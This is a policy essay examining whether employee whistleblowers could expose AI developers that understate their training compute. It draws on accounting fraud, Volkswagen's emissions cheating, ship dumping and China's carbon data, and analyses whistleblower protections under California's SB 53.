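Employees can help an investigation succeed even if they did not start it. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched US government data on employees' allegations with every enforcement action for financial misrepresentation. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees paid higher penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences.

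The following figures come from earlier drafts and may have changed before publication. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, 1,133 companies faced such actions between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of them (13%) had at least one whistleblower complaint. Mintz (2014), another law firm, reported that penalties against companies averaged about $90 million more in cases with a whistleblower, and that those cases lasted ten months longer. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the researchers explain this by saying that whistleblowers bring additional information that regulators have to investigate. An authority that wants tips about training compute should therefore expect them to bring more work as well as better cases.

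Whistleblowers may not cause the higher penalties, because employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract large penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations and the number of executives involved, but these cannot capture everything that makes a fraud serious.

An allegation may also change how a company reports afterwards. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies, and the effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. Wilde's explanation, quoted by Newswise, is that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may start to look more closely.

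According to the US watchdog POGO, Wilde identified 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the Department of Labor between 2003 and 2010 about retaliation for whistleblowing. His sample therefore left out employees who reported fraud and suffered no retaliation, or who suffered it without complaining. Employees may also have complained when misreporting was at its worst, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway.

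If the effect is real and carries over to AI companies, a tip could be useful even if the authority never proved it. A developer that knew an engineer had complained about one omitted training phase would have a reason to declare the next one, but also a reason to tell fewer engineers about it.

### Paying for tips

Rewards seem to make employees more willing to report. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of any money recovered. These rewards matter most in industries where the government is a major customer, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds at healthcare companies and 14% of those elsewhere.

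These percentages imply only about 22 healthcare cases, of which employees exposed nine. The difference was still statistically significant at the 1% level. It remained when the researchers allowed for the possibilities that employees in regulated industries have stronger moral concerns and that healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, so more of their staff can see what executives do. Three of the reward cases had settled, paying the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such suits can take ten years.

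It was hard to profit from a tip without such a law, as Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, found. He tried to bet against Dynegy's shares but stopped when he realised this would break insider-trading rules. A short seller took his information without paying him, and a newspaper refused to pay. He ended up with a small consulting contract from a lawyer who represented shareholders.

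The United States pays for tips about several kinds of offence, including pollution from ships. Its best-known programme is the SEC's, which dates from 2010. According to Mintz, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if high-quality, original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips, although many awards were for tips from earlier years.

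The programme could attract tips without preventing fraud, but Berger and Lee (2022) found that accounting fraud declined when the risk of whistleblowing suddenly rose at companies whose employees had lacked protection under earlier laws. Experiments suggest that rewards increase reporting, according to a literature review that Beri and Baker cite, but the evidence conflicts on whether money weakens people's moral reasons to speak up.

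The same terms might not persuade an AI engineer to report, because a percentage reward depends on the size of the penalty. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI. To match that amount, a 30% reward would require a penalty of about $6.7 million, and a 10% reward would require $20 million. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying a higher percentage for AI violations unless the penalties are large. They add that the reward must stay below the full penalty. Otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and share the difference.

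### False and opportunistic claims

Critics object that rewards also encourage false claims. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting frivolous suits, meaning class actions that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. If rewards encouraged baseless accusations, healthcare companies should have faced a larger share of frivolous suits than other companies, but they faced a smaller share. The test is indirect because it counts class actions, which shareholders bring, rather than tips from employees. A false tip that a regulator discarded would not appear in the data.

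The SEC certainly receives many tips that lead nowhere. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the programme has only 30 to 50 staff to sift them, which works out at 500 to 830 tips per person in 2024. But they argue that false tips weaken compliance only if they succeed. If a company that cheats has a probability t of paying a penalty S, and an honest company has a probability f of paying it because of a false tip, then cheating raises the expected penalty by

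(t − f) × S

If the penalty is $50 million and cheating companies have a 20% chance of being punished, compared with 1% for honest ones, cheating adds $9.5 million to a company's expected penalty. If careless investigation raises an honest company's chance of punishment to 15%, cheating adds only $2.5 million, and more companies will find it worthwhile. An authority can keep the chance of punishing honest companies low by confirming each tip before it acts, but this takes staff time.

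With training compute, confirming the facts may not be enough, because an accurate tip can still be wrong about what the law counts.

### Thirty whistleblowers and their motives

The study by Beri and Baker gives a fuller picture of who reports. Baker also co-wrote the RAND paper on verification. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing, at 23%.

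At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. At least 33% had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Rewards could probably motivate more people than that, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The most common deterrents were social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report, each of which affected at least 40% of the whistleblowers.

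Their fears were often justified. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% suffered damage to their careers. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unknown. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. At least two thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it.

About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least 90% understood the general nature and scale of what their organisation was doing. Few engineers at an AI company would understand a false declaration that well. But 20% to 33% of the insiders had taken part in the wrongdoing, so some people who help to falsify a figure may also report it.

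The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what separates them from colleagues who stayed silent, or how often a grudge leads to a false accusation. It favours famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. It is also 73% American. With 30 cases, chance alone could move a figure like the 27% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. However, Beri and Baker found that studies of less famous whistleblowers report similar moral motives and the same tendency to turn to outsiders over time.

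### WorldCom

WorldCom, one of the companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample, shows how insiders can use a company's own records to prove that a number is false. It was one of the largest US telephone companies and paid other networks fees, called line costs, to carry its customers' calls. These fees are an ordinary expense and reduce profit in full in the year they arise, while the cost of building a network is an investment that a company can spread over many years. If a company wrongly books $1 billion of expenses as an investment with a ten-year life, its profit in the first year is $900 million too high.

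From 2001, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had accounting staff move billions of dollars of line costs into investment accounts. Two mid-level accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, were uneasy enough to consider resigning, but stayed and helped make the entries.

In May 2002, a manager sent the company's internal auditors a newspaper article about Kim Emigh, who had lost his job there after objecting to an order to book labour costs as investment. The auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, began asking about roughly $2 billion of investment spending that nobody seemed to have authorised. Finance staff called it "prepaid capacity" but could not explain what that meant. Gene Morse, a member of Cooper's team, searched the accounting system and traced the money back to the line-cost accounts.

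Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but Cooper went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. The company's controller, David Myers, admitted he had nothing to support the entries. On 25 June 2002, WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion over five quarters, and it filed for bankruptcy the following month. Investigators later put the total misstatement at about $11 billion. Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor, had approved the accounts for 2001.

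If the invented developer disguised its omitted phase as work for customers, it would also be recording a real cost under the wrong heading. An internal auditor with access to the scheduler's log and to records of customer use could trace the discrepancy much as Cooper did. But Cooper also had the authority to ask questions, and she could go to a board committee when an executive told her to wait. An AI developer decides whether its internal auditors may examine compute records.

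Emigh's complaint concerned labour costs at one part of WorldCom and proved nothing about line costs, but it gave Cooper's auditors a reason to look at how the company booked investments. Vinson and Normand knew much more than Emigh did, and the fraud could have lasted longer if the auditors had depended on employees like them to come forward.

### What accounts have that compute figures lack

Accountants share detailed rules, and WorldCom's entries plainly broke them. The European Commission's guidelines provide some rules of this kind for training compute, while California's statute is less specific. An engineer in California who suspects that her employer has misclassified some work may find no rule to support her suspicion.

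US law requires listed companies to have an outside firm audit their accounts every year. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to have its compute figure audited. This gap should not be overstated, since Andersen approved WorldCom's accounts and auditors exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in the class-action study. Auditors also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Still, when auditors ask questions, more people inside a company have to explain its numbers, and those people may later become witnesses. Auditors also give an uneasy employee an outsider to talk to.

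Accounts leave an audit trail because bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two places. When WorldCom's staff added an amount to an investment account, they had to remove it from an expense account, so Morse could trace it. Scheduler logs, checkpoints and cloud bills also leave a trail, but no common standard connects them. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe would come closer to bookkeeping, because the operator would have to assign every chip-hour to some activity.

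Compute figures have one advantage over many accounting figures, because they describe a physical process that leaves traces in electricity and chip use. An estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills has no such trace.

Accounting fraud also gives outsiders a reason to investigate. Shareholders lose money when a fraud is exposed, so their lawyers sue, short sellers look for the next case, and newspapers have a large audience for the story. Few people outside an AI developer would lose money because it declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^26. With fewer outsiders looking, insiders might account for a larger share of the false compute figures that are exposed, even if a smaller share of all false figures were exposed.

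## What insider tips have caught in emissions fraud

Emissions fraud resembles compute misreporting more closely than accounting fraud does. In both, a company measures a physical quantity itself, reports it to an authority and gains if the number is low. Outsiders can check the number, but only with equipment and access. Insiders have behaved very differently in two well-documented kinds of emissions fraud. Dozens of people at Volkswagen knew that its diesel cars contained software for cheating pollution tests, yet court records show nobody telling a US regulator for about nine years. Reports from crew members, however, have led to most US prosecutions over ships dumping oily waste at sea.

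### How Volkswagen's secret came out

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The carmaker runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a speed pattern that the regulators publish, and submits the results. It must also describe any device that alters how the emission controls work.

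Volkswagen's software recognised that pattern and ran the emission controls fully during a test. On the road, it cut them back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the US standard. Under US law, such software is a defeat device. Volkswagen admitted this in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which included a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

The suspicion came from outside researchers at West Virginia University, who measured the exhaust of three diesel vehicles on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group. Two of the three, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the NOx that the test allowed. Ewing reports in *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* that the research began with a grant of only $70,000. It showed that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but not why.

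Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the company hid the reason for them for 17 months. Oliver Schmidt, who ran its US office for dealing with regulators, wrote to a colleague that April, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The email appears in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt with conspiracy* (2016), a copy of an FBI agent's sworn statement. In May, Schmidt sent the head of Volkswagen's US business an analysis that put possible penalties at up to $37,500 per car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or as much as $22.5 billion in total.

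CARB kept asking questions, and Volkswagen's engineers answered with false technical explanations. The Qatar Tribune reports that in October 2014 they proposed a recall to update the software, and that the regulators at first accepted their assurances that it would work. An update from around that time made the software better at recognising a test by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

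By summer 2015, the regulators were threatening not to certify the next year's models. On 5 August, Schmidt and his successor in the US office, Stuart Johnson, gave CARB's Alberto Ayala a thick binder of technical information. Ewing reports that Ayala's engineers analysed it for a week, found it made no sense and concluded that only a defeat device could explain the results. On 18 August, Johnson admitted to Ayala that the cars contained one. Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

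Court records describe the first disclosure differently. According to the plea agreement, an unnamed employee first told US regulators about the cheating at a meeting with CARB on 19 August, against his superiors' instructions. The FBI complaint calls him Cooperating Witness 1 and places him in engine development. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) identifies the witness as Johnson, but Johnson ran the US compliance office, so two employees probably spoke on consecutive days. In both accounts, an employee told CARB about two weeks before the company did.

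Outside measurement therefore raised the suspicion, and Volkswagen employees confirmed the cause only when CARB's engineers had largely worked it out and regulators were withholding permission to sell cars. The confirmation still mattered, because the engineers had reached their conclusion by elimination and Volkswagen could have kept offering new excuses.

Volkswagen's larger, 3-litre engines had a second defeat device, which is another reason not to give insiders too much credit. Staff of its subsidiary Audi told CARB in March 2015 that these engines did not have the same problem as the smaller ones, and CARB approved them the next day. After the scandal broke, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On 2 November it accused Volkswagen of having one in the 3-litre engines too. Volkswagen denied this the same day,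 and Audi admitted it 17 days later.

Anyone can hire a car and measure its exhaust on the road, but a customer who uses a finished AI model cannot measure how many operations went into training it. The nearest substitute, an independent record of the cluster's electricity use, could not show which model the chips were training. CARB could wait for outsiders to raise suspicions about emissions, but an authority that did the same for training compute might wait indefinitely.

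### Who at Volkswagen knew, and whom they told

Nobody has published a full count of the people who knew about Volkswagen's emissions fraud, but several figures suggest a few dozen. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted documents on US emissions in 2015. A German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, and AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that 31 more people were then facing charges in four other proceedings. The last of those trials, with six defendants, opened more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. The convictions are not final, and the remaining defendants may be innocent or have known only part of what happened.

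The true number may be higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *VW diesel cheating an 'open secret' within company, report alleges* says the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung called the cheating an "open secret" in the diesel-engine group. Some staff at an engineering company half owned by Volkswagen also helped create the software. Even so, those who knew were a small part of a brand development division with about 10,000 employees.

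Several of them took their objections to superiors inside the company. In autumn 2006, junior engineers raised concerns with the head of engine development, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2011, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, someone involved in the deception alerted a senior manager in another department, who apparently did nothing. In July 2012, engineers who suspected the software was damaging the exhaust systems explained it to two more supervisors. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

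Bosch supplied the original engine software. The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen said to be warned years ago about illegal emissions tricks* (2015) cites a German report of a 2007 letter in which Bosch warned Volkswagen not to use the software in normal driving. DW's *Bosch implicated in VW cheating* describes another letter from that year, in which a Bosch employee reportedly advised Volkswagen to remove a description of the function from official documents. Bosch has denied taking part in the deception or knowing of it. Staff at cloud providers may likewise notice signs of misreported training compute and raise them only with the customer.

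One unconfirmed account would give insiders a larger role. In November 2015, CARB's head, Mary Nichols, told the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche that EU officials had alerted the group behind the road tests to possible cheating. The magazine reported that a Volkswagen supplier had informed the European Commission in 2011 and that the Commission had failed to act. If the account is true, a tip helped prompt the road tests, but only after the Commission had ignored it for some time.

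The illustrative reporting rate from earlier can be tried on this case. If 40 people knew for nine years and each had a 0.5% chance a year of telling a US regulator, the probability of at least one report would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)^(40 × 9) ≈ 84%

At 0.1% a year, the chance of an external report would be about 30%. No such report is known from before August 2015, which fits the lower rate better. One case is not enough to establish the rate, and some of the 40 probably learned of the software late. But external reports can be very rare even in a company where people object internally.

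Even after the scandal broke, Volkswagen's investigators struggled with employees' reluctance to come forward, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2015), until the company offered an amnesty with a short deadline. About 50 employees had come forward by the time it expired, Business Recorder reports. So a promise of protection can bring out many witnesses quickly, at least once everyone knows that something is wrong. Questioning people under threat of punishment may work less well. The German trials have led to more than 30 investigations into suspected false testimony, according to dpa-AFX.

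Reporting outside the company is still risky. In September 2026, a German labour court ordered Volkswagen to pay about €200,000 in salary to a manager it had dismissed, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil* (2026). Volkswagen accused him of passing internal audit reports on two van models to the police and the media. The court found that Volkswagen had acted too late when it dismissed him without notice, but it upheld a later dismissal with notice. He and a colleague have so far lost their claim for damages, which is now before Germany's highest labour court.

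### Ships that dump oily waste

Water, fuel and lubricating oil collect at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, the crew must separate the oil before discharging the water and record each operation in an Oil Record Book. Treating the waste or unloading it in port takes time and money, so some crews fit a bypass, or "magic pipe", that carries the waste past the separator into the sea. They leave the discharge out of the book or record that the separator treated it.

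The invented developer's declaration is false in the same way, because it leaves out an operation. On a ship, however, the people who handle the waste often know what the book should contain. The dumping may happen far from US waters, but arriving in a US port with a false book is an offence in the United States, so prosecutors can base a case on the record. The Center for Public Integrity's *Illegal ocean dumping persists despite DOJ crackdown* describes a case that began when a crew member of the cargo ship *Americana* told the US Coast Guard about a magic pipe. Four companies pleaded guilty to 32 felony counts.

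Crew members who report dumping often bring evidence. Emery (2012) recounts how Salvador Lopez handed a note to someone inspecting his ship, then pulled out his phone, which held hundreds of photographs of the dumping. In a case against Overseas Shipholding Group, one crewman had kept a journal hidden inside another book. An engineer the company was sending home to the Philippines reached the Coast Guard with the help of a hotel night clerk.

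The US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court pay up to half of the fine to people whose information leads to a conviction (National Whistleblower Center, *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?*). Judges decide the amount, which varies widely.

| Case | Fine | Award | Share of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner in Washington State, 2007 | $500,000 | $250,000 to one crew member | 50% |
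| Dumping by a ship in 2020 | $2 million | $150,000 to each of three | 22.5% |
| Overseas Shipholding Group, 2007 | $37 million | $437,500 to each of twelve | 14% |
| Princess Cruise Lines | $40 million | $1 million to one crew member | 2.5% |

The figures come, in order, from Marine Link's *Ship Owner Fined, Whistleblower Rewarded* (2007), the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, the Center for Public Integrity, and another law firm, Mahany & Ertl. The shares in the two largest cases may be low partly because some of the fines were under other laws, which do not count towards the award.

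Two estimates of how many ship pollution prosecutions begin with crew reports differ, but both are high. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) cites a Justice Department figure of more than 50% for cases involving oily water separators. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) examined the court records of 100 prosecutions and credited whistleblowers in 76. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, so it may define credit generously. Even the lower figure is about three times the share in the study by Dyck and colleagues, where employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds that management did not reveal itself.

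Like the figures for accounting fraud, these shares cover only the cases that came to light. Crew reports may account for most of those cases simply because nobody else is watching at sea.

The main criticism of the awards is that they give crew members a reason to delay reporting, because the reward is based on the fine and a larger offence may bring a larger fine. Maritime Professional describes crew members who gathered evidence for months and waited for a US port instead of telling the company's safety contact ashore, who could have stopped the dumping. The Justice Department has defended the awards in court. A brief quoted in slides from the Environmental Law Institute (2019) argues that they repay crew members for the risk and encourage people on other ships to come forward.

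### Falsified carbon data in China

China's carbon market shows what an authority can find by inspection. The market began trading in 2021 and covers power stations, which must buy allowances if they emit too much carbon dioxide for each unit of electricity. A plant can calculate its emissions from the coal it burns:

carbon dioxide = tonnes of coal × carbon content × 44/12

The last factor converts the mass of carbon into that of carbon dioxide. If a plant burns 1 million tonnes of coal with a carbon content of 60%, it emits 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it sends the laboratory a false sample with a carbon content of 50%, its calculated emissions fall to 1.83 million tonnes, even though the arithmetic is correct. A developer could lower its declared compute in the same way by entering a falsely low utilisation figure.

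On 14 March 2022, China's environment ministry named four firms that had helped power companies prepare or check their carbon data. The ministry had sent out 31 inspection teams between October and December 2021, and China Daily reports that it found falsified test reports, fake samples and fabricated conclusions. Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* notes that not every accusation applied to every firm, and S&P Global (2022) describes conduct ranging from incompetence to active falsification.

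The ministry's inspections, rather than tips, appear to have produced most of these findings. China Carbon Energy Investment is a partial exception. According to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*, reports had already shown in July 2021 that the firm was falsifying data, which led the ministry to pay more attention to data quality. An insider may have been behind those reports, but their origin is unclear. China Daily's account of a later case, involving two environmental testing firms, credits media reports but does not say who informed the journalists.

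The cases also give less reason to expect that outside auditors would solve the problem for training compute, because some of the firms the ministry named were supposed to verify the emissions figures. An AI developer could likewise choose a compliant auditor, whose staff would then be among the few people able to expose the false figure.

### Applying the conditions to a concealed run

Comparing the ships with Volkswagen suggests four conditions that help insiders expose a false figure. Two industries are too few to tell how much each condition matters, and seafarers differ from car engineers in other ways, such as how long they stay with one employer.

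| Condition | Ships | Volkswagen | Concealed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness who sees both the act and the false record | Engine-room crew know the pipe and the book | Engineers knew the software and the test rules | Researchers see the run, but few see a confidential figure |
| An authority within reach | Inspectors come aboard | Most engineers were in Germany, the regulators in the US | Staff can write to an authority but have no routine visits |
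| Evidence that an official can inspect | Pipes, tanks and oil residue | Software in about 585,000 vehicles | Logs and checkpoints, which the developer can delete |
| A reward | Up to half of the fine | No similar share of the fine | Would have to compete with valuable company shares |

The Oil Record Book meets the first condition because it lists operations one by one. A declared compute figure is a single total that most of the people who did the work may never see. An authority could require developers to keep a dated log of every large training job and have the responsible engineers sign the entries. In the invented example, an engineer on the second phase would then notice that her entry was missing or described other work.

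Whether an authority reaches insiders who will tell the truth depends partly on who attends its meetings. Two days before the August 2015 meeting with CARB, Schmidt wrote that a manager had said Cooperating Witness 1 should stay away so that he would not have to lie consciously. The witness attended anyway and told the truth. An authority that lets a developer choose its own representatives may meet only people who don't know about the omitted training phase or are willing to hide it. The authority could instead ask to speak, without managers present, to the engineers who ran a particular cluster in particular months.

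Evidence of a training run is easier to destroy than a pipe or the software in hundreds of thousands of cars. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of files after a company lawyer told them that an order to preserve documents was imminent, although the company later recovered many of them. An authority with a tip about a concealed run should therefore secure the scheduler logs and checkpoints before the developer learns of the investigation, and ask cloud or power suppliers for their own records.

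A reward large enough to change a seafarer's life might not persuade an AI engineer to come forward. Daniel Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk at OpenAI. Matching that sum would take a fine of $4 million if the whistleblower received half, or about $14 million at the 14% paid in the Overseas Shipholding case. Leniency may matter more than a reward to people who helped conceal the training run. The US government promised not to prosecute either of Volkswagen's cooperating witnesses. An authority could offer better terms to the first person who comes forward, so that anyone who waits for a larger fine risks a colleague reporting first.

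## Protection under California's SB 53 and other US law

State law offers protection against retaliation to an AI engineer in California who reports a concealed training run. How much protection she gets depends on her job, the breach she reports and whom she tells. She cannot claim a share of any SB 53 penalty, whereas a ship's crew member who reports pollution can claim part of the fine.

### Two tiers of protection

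Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code predates SB 53 and covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report information to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who answer questions from a public body conducting an investigation. In either case, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

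An employee does not have to be right to have reasonable cause. An engineer has reasonable cause if she has seen the logs of a second training phase and can explain why they imply total training compute above 10^26 FLOP, even if the developer later shows that it abandoned the phase. Someone who repeats office gossip probably lacks reasonable cause.

The section also protects employees whom their employer only suspects of reporting, and employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. The compliance analyst in the invented company could rely on the protection for refusing if a manager told her to leave out the second phase so that the model would appear to fall below California's threshold.

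SB 53 added a second tier, sections 1107 to 1107.2, for covered employees of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

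| | Section 1102.5 | Sections 1107 to 1107.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
| What they can report | A suspected breach of state or federal law, including SB 53 | A suspected breach of SB 53's safety duties, or a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
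| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or an employee who can investigate or correct the matter | A superior, or a covered employee who can do so |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None stated |

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

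An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a breach, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that she could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the new sections if the company identified and punished her. The institute expects that companies can identify many of the people who report, especially if only a few employees have access to the information, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies to try to identify them.

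### What an employee could win

An employee who sues under the new sections must first show that her report probably contributed to the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose the invented developer, citing poor performance, dismisses an engineer three weeks after she reports the second phase. It would need strong evidence, such as critical reviews that managers wrote before her report. According to LawAI, other parts of the Labor Code shift the burden of proof in the same way for employees who rely on section 1102.5.

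A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force if the developer appeals. An employee who wins the case can also recover legal fees.

Under section 1102.5, an employer that retaliates may have to pay each affected employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. LawAI considers the penalty far too small to deter such a company, though damages in a lawsuit could cost it more.

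The new sections leave it unclear whether employees can recover some of those damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the sections do not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that they let employers send disputes to private arbitration. But employees keep their remedies under other California laws. Luskin notes that California courts allow people to sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and thinks that many AI employees may find this easier than meeting SB 53's definitions.

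### Which law a false compute figure breaks

An employee who reports misstated compute needs to identify a breach of law. SB 53 does not require developers to file a compute figure, so a false one is not obviously a breach. It matters mainly because it hides the fact that the developer owes the duties that apply above 10^26 FLOP.

The invented developer's true total is 1.4 × 10^26, so it must publish a transparency report if it releases its model. A tip that the company released a frontier model without this report identifies a breach, but a tip that it misstated its compute may not. A large frontier developer would have further duties, including publishing a safety framework that applies to the model and providing summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

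An employee's protection therefore depends partly on when she reports. The transparency report is not due until release, so a smaller developer might have broken no part of SB 53 while the second phase was still running. An engineer who spoke up then would have to argue that she reasonably believed it had. At a large developer she would have a stronger case, because the duty to publish a framework does not depend on a release. An employee who refuses to help is also in a better position than one who reports early, since section 1102.5 covers refusals to take part in an activity that *would* result in a breach.

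The false figure could itself lead to a breach of SB 53, which prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Suppose the developer's framework promises new safety tests whenever a model's training compute grows by more than 50%. The omitted phase increased the invented model's compute by 75%, so the framework would require new tests. If the developer skipped them and announced that it had followed its framework, an engineer could report the announcement as false. LawAI counts this protection as one of SB 53's main achievements, because employees could not previously rely on state whistleblower law when reporting such statements to the authorities.

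Section 1102.5 refers to state and federal statutes and to local, state and federal rules, which do not include the EU's AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore have no protection under Californian law if she tells the AI Office that the hypothetical developer's declaration to the European Commission omits a training phase. She would be safer if she also told California's Attorney General that the same phase had taken the model over the state's compute threshold.

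### When the employer denies being a frontier developer

The second tier applies only to frontier developers. The invented developer would say that its model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is not a frontier developer and sections 1107 to 1107.2 do not apply to it. To rely on those sections, a dismissed employee would first have to prove the fact that her employer had concealed.

Section 1102.5 avoids much of this problem because it applies to all employers. For example, a training run that used 66 million chip-hours at a true utilisation of 40%, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would total 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A cluster operator who assumed 45% utilisation would calculate 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that her employer had evaded SB 53. Section 1102.5 would still protect her if her assumption was reasonable. The second tier might not, because its text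 applies the reasonable-belief test to what the information discloses, not to whether the company is a frontier developer.

The definition does help an employee by counting the compute that a company intends to use. Budgets, chip reservations and training plans could therefore establish the company's status even if nobody kept complete logs. A company that has already trained another model above the threshold cannot argue that it falls outside the definition. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large.

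Frontier developers must give covered employees a clear notice of their rights, either by displaying it at work or by sending it to them every year. A developer that used a false figure to stay below the threshold would presumably give no notice and set up no anonymous channel, so employees who knew of a concealed run would be among the least likely to know that the law protects them.

### A cluster operator, a finance analyst and a data-centre contractor

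Suppose a cluster operator at the invented company knows from her logs that the two phases used 97 million chip-hours, and from the engineers that utilisation was about 40%. She can calculate the true total compute and see that the company has released the model without a transparency report. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told her manager, the Attorney General or the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' safety reports.

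It is less clear whether she is a covered employee. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because critical safety incidents include certain thefts of model weights. An operator who controls access to the model's checkpoints might then qualify. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or even only those who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Under either reading, she can rely on the first tier for a tip about a breach of SB 53.

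A finance analyst is much less likely to be covered. Whether section 1102.5 protects her depends on how much she can infer from the accounts. At the example's price and utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. If she sees that the company charged $194 million of chip time to one model, she has a reasonable basis for thinking that the model crossed the threshold. If she sees only $83 million recorded as the cost of serving customers, she can hardly identify a breach of SB 53.

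She may still have reasonable cause to suspect a different offence, such as false accounts. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of any state or federal statute, so she could report that offence without knowing anything about training compute. An investigator who traced the money might then find the second phase.

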